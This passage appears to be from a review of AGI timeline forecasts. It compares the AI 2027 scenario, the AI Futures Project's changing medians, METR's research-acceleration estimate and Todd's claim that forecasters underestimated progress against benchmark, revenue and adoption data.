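The most important forecasts can't be judged yet, since Altman's deadline for AGI is January 2029 and Amodei's range includes 2027. Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, then tries to make the prediction precise enough to test. It says the forecast is unlikely to come true and that it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted intermediate steps, which people could have used in 2025 or 2026 to check whether the forecast was on course.

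### AI 2027

The most detailed set of intermediate steps came from outside the companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, in which AI automates programming by early 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within the year. The company slows down in one ending and races on in the other.

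The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but many readers took it to be the date by which they thought AGI more likely than not. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030 and spreads the rest over later years considers 2027 the most likely year, but reaches a 50% chance only in 2030. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

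#### How closely events followed the scenario

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, had more data and put the figure at 70% to 90%. In the scenario, automated programming arrives 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace it would take 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.3 years, until mid-2027.

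The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company's annualised revenue would be $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It correctly predicted that agents would impress people in selected examples but be unreliable in practice. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The writers consider their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

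They graded their own work, and the August estimate leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the incorrect one for SWE-bench. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore be due to the change in method.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average hides the most important measure, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The story depends on that speed-up, and the grading put its progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start, in April 2025, but that it had since grown about as fast as they expected. Both can be right. Suppose someone believes a child is 100 centimetres tall and predicts 106 next year, but the child is really 95 and grows to 101. The child grew 6 centimetres, as predicted, but measured from the mistaken 100, the growth is only 1 centimetre out of 6, or 17%. The starting error still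 matters, because a smaller speed-up takes longer to reach the level at which AI transforms research.

Naam's objection is harder to answer. He found that, at 80% success, the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. His comparison uses no detailed data from Anthropic, which had not published any and may be ahead of the other two.

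#### Changes of date in both directions

The writers' medians moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January–February 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
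| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when such a company would choose the AI alone over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. Since August the forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows development.

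In early 2026, newspapers overstated how much later the AI Futures Project's forecasts had become. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several compared the old most likely year with a new median, or mistook the output of a model run with Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. By April the forecast dates were already moving earlier again. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

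The ranges around these dates are wide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that in August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. A two-year change in a median is small compared with Lifland's range of more than 40 years.

The largest change in expectations came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, together with its tentative estimate that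 AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, a level their scenario did not reach until five months later. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

A lot depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If the pace was 1.4 times the old one and AI contributed the same proportion, AI's own effect would be about 1.3 (1.4^0.8), not 1.7 (2^0.8). METR also says that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. However, Lifland and colleagues ran other calculations, including extrapolations of how much work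 Anthropic has automated, and most of these pointed to 2027 or the first half of 2028.

### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that AI had improved faster over the previous 18 months than almost everyone had expected. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He includes his own errors, most of which were also underestimates.

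The LEAP and AI Impacts results support him, and so does revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted annualised revenue of only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The people who underestimated progress were mainly those in broad panels, so "almost everyone" is an overstatement. People who already expected rapid progress were close or slightly too early. The AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and *AI 2027* was too fast overall. The underestimates also share a cause, which is that the faster trend that began in 2024 continued, so they are closer to one mistake than to many separate ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether that trend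 would last, and that he often guessed halfway between it and the old one.

He is also too kind to the lab leaders. His rule is that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Amodei's prediction about code fits the slow end of that range, and only at his own company. If Altman's four years to AGI stretched in the same way, they could become as many as twelve, moving his deadline from January 2029 to as late as 2037. The rule may not hold for longer predictions, but an error of that size would matter a great deal to anyone planning around AGI.

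Most of Todd's evidence is about benchmarks and revenue, and people who expected fast progress chose many of the questions. Two of the three organisers of the AI Digest survey, Dean and Lifland, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and about half of their questions concerned tests related to AI research. Choosing such topics makes AI's progress look faster than it would on a random sample of human work. This bias doesn't explain why forecasters guessed too low, because they knew which tests they were forecasting, but it does make it harder to extend the conclusion to work that no benchmark covers.

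An older result is a reason to take that limit seriously. Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier Metaculus forecasting tournament found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Revenue in 2025 and 2026 broke that pattern, which makes it Todd's best evidence. Revenue measures what customers actually spend, and a company cannot train a model to score well on it as it can on a test. But some customers may be spending in the hope of benefits that have not arrived. Second Thoughts calls the companies' sales extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest.

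The adoption figures are weaker evidence than Todd implies. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. But they started from the organisers' outdated figure of 2% for late 2024, when the actual share was about 4%. They therefore expected AI's share to double, but it grew by only about 40%.

AI had no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026, as Todd acknowledges. One possible sign of an effect on jobs is that workers with a year of experience or less made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some LEAP panellists attributed this to AI and others to the wider economy. Profits outside the AI industry have also changed little. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit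 stayed at 37%.

Todd answers that he and most other forecasters had predicted small economic effects by this date, so finding small effects does not show that they overestimated AI. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while. This is a fair defence, but it also means the forecasters got the economic effects about right and should not be counted as having underestimated them.
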